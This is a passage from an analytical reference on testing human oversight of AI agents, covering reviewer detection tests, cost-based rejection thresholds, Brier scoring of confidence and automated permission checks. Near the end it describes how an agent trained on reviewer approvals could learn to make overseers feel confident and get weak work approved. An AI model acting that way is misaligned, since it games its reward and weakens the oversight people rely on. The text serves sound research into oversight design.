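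It is therefore unclear how anyone will test whether oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the overseer has been told about automation bias and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could measure whether overseers detect the system's errors while monitoring it for a set period. The checklist is cheap, but ineffective oversight may pass it. The experiment provides evidence of whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, may not carry over to other settings, and might need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement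 could count as compliant.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations concerned. However, the ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and reasons and to test the process on a sample. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is similar to planting test cases.

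### Three positions on what to measure

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They recommend measuring this with signal detection theory, which separates detection ability (d′) from the response threshold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same theory to monitoring and lists reasons why an overseer may miss a warning sign, including a badly designed interface and too little time. A low d′ may therefore result from the display rather than the reviewer.

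In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

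Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to support overseers as well as test them. They recommend breaks, rotation, practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that discourage careful review. They also recommend planting known errors and giving overseers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining.

None of these positions depends on how confident reviewers are. The case for scoring calibration and most of the replies to objections are therefore this reference's own reasoning from the formulas and experiments already described. Arguments from other people are attributed by name.

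### Setting the threshold by cost

The best argument for collecting probabilities is that an organisation could decide how much risk to accept, instead of leaving it to each reviewer's instinct. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a false rejection. Then

Expected cost of approving = q × M

Expected cost of rejecting = (1 − q) × R

Rejecting is cheaper whenever

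q > R / (M + R)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the reviewer should reject whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A reviewer who is 95% sure that an action is safe should therefore reject it. Measured in false rejections, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from approving and 0.95 from rejecting.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false rejection | Reject if the chance of harm exceeds | How sure the reviewer must be that the action is safe |
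|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 99.90% |

Most people would probably approve an action they were 95% sure was safe, and unless they stated that probability, nobody would notice that this breaks the organisation's policy. If 1% of flagged actions are harmful, and the policy treats approving a harmful action as 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, then an action the reviewer knows nothing about is just over the limit, and the reviewer needs some positive reason to approve it.

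Reviewers can often check instead of guessing. Suppose listing the files that a command would delete settles the question and is a tenth as bad as a false rejection. Checking is then better than approving or rejecting outright for any chance of harm between 0.1% and 90%. A developer who is "95% sure" about the ".tmp" files should list them before deciding.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on good calibration at the very top of the scale. A reviewer who says "99.5% safe" when the true figure is 95.5% is off by only 4 percentage points, which would look excellent on most calibration curves. But the real chance of harm is 4.5%, more than four times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the actions a reviewer calls "99.5% safe" are harmful less than once in 101 times, an organisation would need about 300 of them in a row with no harmful ones, and a reference answer for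 each. People may be unable to tell 99% from 99.9% by introspection, in which case the organisation would do better to require a check for every action of that type.

### Sending doubtful decisions to a second reviewer

A team could also use reviewers' confidence ratings to choose which approvals a colleague rechecks. This requires only confidence discrimination, meaning that reviewers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because the team can learn where to put the cut-off even if the ratings are too high.

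In *Looks Fine to Me*, 34 of the 43 missed defects came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5, so rechecking only the work rated 3 or below would have reached at most 9 of them (21%). A second reviewer who fixed defects at the participants' own rate of 39% would have fixed three or four of those, leaving about 39 missed defects.

Rechecking the solutions rated 3 or less may be no better than rechecking solutions at random, depending on how many sound solutions also received those ratings. If a fifth of all solutions did, the ratings would not have helped in choosing which to recheck.

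Thoroughness ratings might be a better signal than confidence ratings, since they differed more between fixed and missed defects. But they were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a team would first need to know each reviewer's usual rating.

A fixed cut-off also assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. In Yorke's experiment, eight set-ups of the same language model sorted parliamentary questions by topic with nearly equal accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yet a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of the answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and some came from a point in the output before the final answer. Two equally accurate reviewers would cause a similar problem if one said "90%" where the other said "99%".

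### Why the Brier score rewards honest reports

If an organisation scores confidence, reviewers have a reason to report whatever gives the best score. With the Brier score, this is what they actually believe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a decision has probability p of being correct but reports f. The expected penalty is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the reported probability f, and the first is zero only if f equals p. A reviewer who believes the probability is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.25 for reporting either 50% or 90%.

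Other plausible scores can reward reviewers for misreporting their confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a reviewer who is 70% sure could expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Calibration error is also a poor incentive, because reviewers can bring it close to zero by reporting their average accuracy every time.

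### What the Brier score fails to prevent

A reviewer can get a good Brier score without reading any of the actions. If 1% of the queue is harmful, someone who approves everything and always says "99% sure" can expect a penalty of 0.0099 per action. Perfect review would reduce this to zero, which lowers the total penalty over forty actions by about 0.4. That is about half the penalty for a single wrong decision at 90% confidence, so the score gives reviewers very little incentive to read the actions. The incentive is much stronger in a test where half the actions are harmful, because a reviewer who doesn't read them can expect a penalty of 0.25 per action.

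The score also gives reviewers no reason to choose the right threshold. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 5% chance that an action is harmful. Approving it with 95% confidence and rejecting it with 5% confidence have the same expected penalty, 0.0475. If the confidence scale starts at 50%, the score discourages caution. A reviewer who rejects the action must report at least 50% confidence, which raises the expected penalty to at least 0.25, even though rejecting is the right decision when a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection.

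An organisation can avoid this by asking for the probability of harm and scoring the decision separately, with 100 penalty points for a miss and 1 for a false rejection. The stated probability then affects only the Brier score, and the decision affects only the penalty, so reviewers do best by reporting their honest probability and rejecting an action when approving it has the higher expected penalty. One miss would still dominate a person's total for months, so this works better for a team than for an individual.

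The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy also assumes that reviewers want the best average score. If only the top scorer wins a prize, someone in the middle of the ranking may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping to be lucky, because finishing tenth earns no more than finishing last. Reviewers who report honestly can also still misjudge how likely they are to be right. In Martin and Mandel's experiment, people who received a score after every answer did not become better calibrated.

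### Practical objections

Most reviewers see far fewer than the 96 or so harmful actions needed to estimate one person's miss rate with reasonable precision, and calibration near the cost threshold is no easier to establish. This is a good reason not to rank individuals. It is a weaker objection to scoring a team or a display, because the pooled results of ten reviewers may be enough to detect a large difference between two displays.

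Calibration is also hard to score when the correct answer is disputed. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once, so there may be no agreed answer about whether a system's output was unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that someone has to choose a standard before measuring how well people detect unfairness. Disputed answers affect miss rates as much as calibration, so they don't justify measuring miss rates while leaving out confidence.

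Dropping the disputed cases would make reviewers look better than they are. Yorke saw this effect with the language model, where keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised the measured accuracy of the main set-up from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. An organisation that leaves out disputed actions should therefore report how many there were.

Rating every decision would be tedious. At five seconds per rating, forty prompts a day would take just over three minutes, but the greater risk is that reviewers start clicking the same number each time. To measure calibration, an organisation could ask for a rating on one prompt in ten, chosen at random, after the reviewer has decided. Over 220 working days, this would give about 880 ratings per reviewer. Using ratings to send doubtful decisions to a colleague would require one for every decision, and the result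 from the coding study gives little reason to think this use would justify ten times as many ratings.

Any of these measures may also lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and Mitchell and colleagues raise it about monitoring reviewers in general. The Brier score keeps reviewers from gaining by misreporting their confidence, but they can still learn to recognise planted cases, warn colleagues about them or leave the hard actions to someone else.

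The agent could also learn to exploit reviewers' confidence ratings. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent summaries, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such summaries. Confidence ratings could make this worse if they were used in training, because an agent rewarded more for confident approvals would learn to make reviewers feel confident. Organisations should therefore keep these ratings out of the training data for agents.

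### Who gets the blame

An employer can hold a written confidence rating against a worker. If an approved deletion destroys a database, the employer can cite the reviewer's 95% confidence to shift attention away from the prompt, which never listed the files. This extends Green's criticism, since a calibration score could make ineffective oversight look scientific while adding a named person to blame. EDPS likewise warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues call behavioural monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and note that employers could reuse the data for performance reviews.

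Blaming reviewers for confident mistakes would also distort the measurement. If being wrong at 95% leads to a disciplinary meeting and being wrong at 60% doesn't, reviewers will say "60%" even when they are surer than that, although the Brier score rewards honest ratings. An organisation that wants honest ratings has to keep them out of decisions about discipline and pay. It could show individuals their own results privately and publish only the team's.

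Calibration data can also count against the employer or the vendor. If twenty reviewers are highly confident and wrong about the same type of command, the cause is probably the display. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a test showing that reviewers were 95% sure of most of their misses would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Whether scoring protects workers or exposes them to blame depends mainly on who holds the results and what the holder is required to do with them.

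Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an AI's output. A developer who supervises their own agent always benefits, because approval lets the work continue, and no scoring rule removes that incentive.

### Replacing the reviewer

A more fundamental objection is that organisations should stop asking people to review individual actions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues this for code, on the grounds that coding agents now achieve each goal of code review at least as well as people do. It also argues that people approve an agent's code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Agents also produce more code than people can review, so the queue grows until it cancels out the time the agents save.

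This objection is persuasive for obviously dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check stopped 89% of them, while the testers refused 13.6%. An organisation with similar results would gain far more from using the check than from improving its reviewers' calibration.

The argument is weaker when the danger depends on what the user wanted. The automatic checks in the AmPermBench tests could barely tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones until someone wrote down the limits. Deciding what an agent may do is a human task, even if people no longer approve each command. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a related claim, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

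Calibration still matters when checks are automated. An automatic check that reports a probability of harm needs a threshold based on the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, just as a human reviewer does. Its calibration is much easier to measure, because an organisation can run it on thousands of labelled actions without tiring or monitoring reviewers. If the decisions left to people are few and difficult, people are also most likely to be overconfident about them, so measuring their confidence would still be useful.

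### What different sets of measures would reveal

An organisation could choose between four sets of measures:

- **Activity:** approval rate and review time
- **Ordinary confidence:** confidence ratings for everyday approvals, compared with any harm that later comes to light
- **Detection test:** decisions on planted harmful actions and on harmless ones that look suspicious, giving misses, false rejections, d′ and the threshold
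- **Detection test with probabilities:** the same test, with the reviewer's stated chance of harm for each action

They would reveal different weaknesses:

| Weakness | Activity | Ordinary confidence | Detection test | Detection test with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without reading | Suggests it | No, may look well calibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones | No | Only if enough harm comes to light | Yes | Yes |
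| Recognises a risk but approves anyway | No | Rarely | Shows the misses, not the reason | Yes |
| Is as sure of misses as of correct approvals | No | Only if enough harm comes to light | No | Yes |
| Is too sure of wrong rejections | No | No | Shows the rejections, not the confidence | Yes |
| Misses a kind of harm that nobody planted | No | Only if it comes to light | No | No |

Ordinary confidence ratings are the easiest way to add calibration, but they are a poor choice on their own because a reviewer who catches nothing can still score well, and they provide little information about harm that nobody discovers. The detection test is much more useful for safety, even without probabilities. An organisation that can add only one new measure should count misses and false rejections.

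Asking reviewers for probabilities in that test helps explain the misses. Suppose two reviewers each approve 40 of 100 planted harmful actions. The first gives 30 of those a 10% chance of harm and 10 a 0.5% chance. The second gives 4 a 10% chance and 36 a 0.5% chance. They have the same miss rate, and if they also reject the same number of harmless actions, they have the same d′ and threshold.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the first reviewer should have rejected the 30 actions they rated at 10%. Doing so would reduce their misses from 40 to 10, but it would add false rejections if they also rate many harmless actions at 10%. The same rule would reduce the second reviewer's misses only from 40 to 36. The first reviewer needs a clearer policy, while the second needs better information about the actions. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seem closer to the second reviewer,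 since they were confident in their judgment on most of the defects they missed.

There is good reason to include calibration in tests of a display or a review process, as long as it is reported alongside misses and false rejections and never in place of them. There is much less reason to use it to judge individual reviewers or as a condition for letting an action run. Most developers who supervise their own agents have no employer who would plant test cases for them, so the agent's vendor may be the only one able to run such a test. Anthropic has already run most of such a test by showing a dangerous command to 1,053 people, and adding one question about the chance of harm could show whether those who approved it had doubts.
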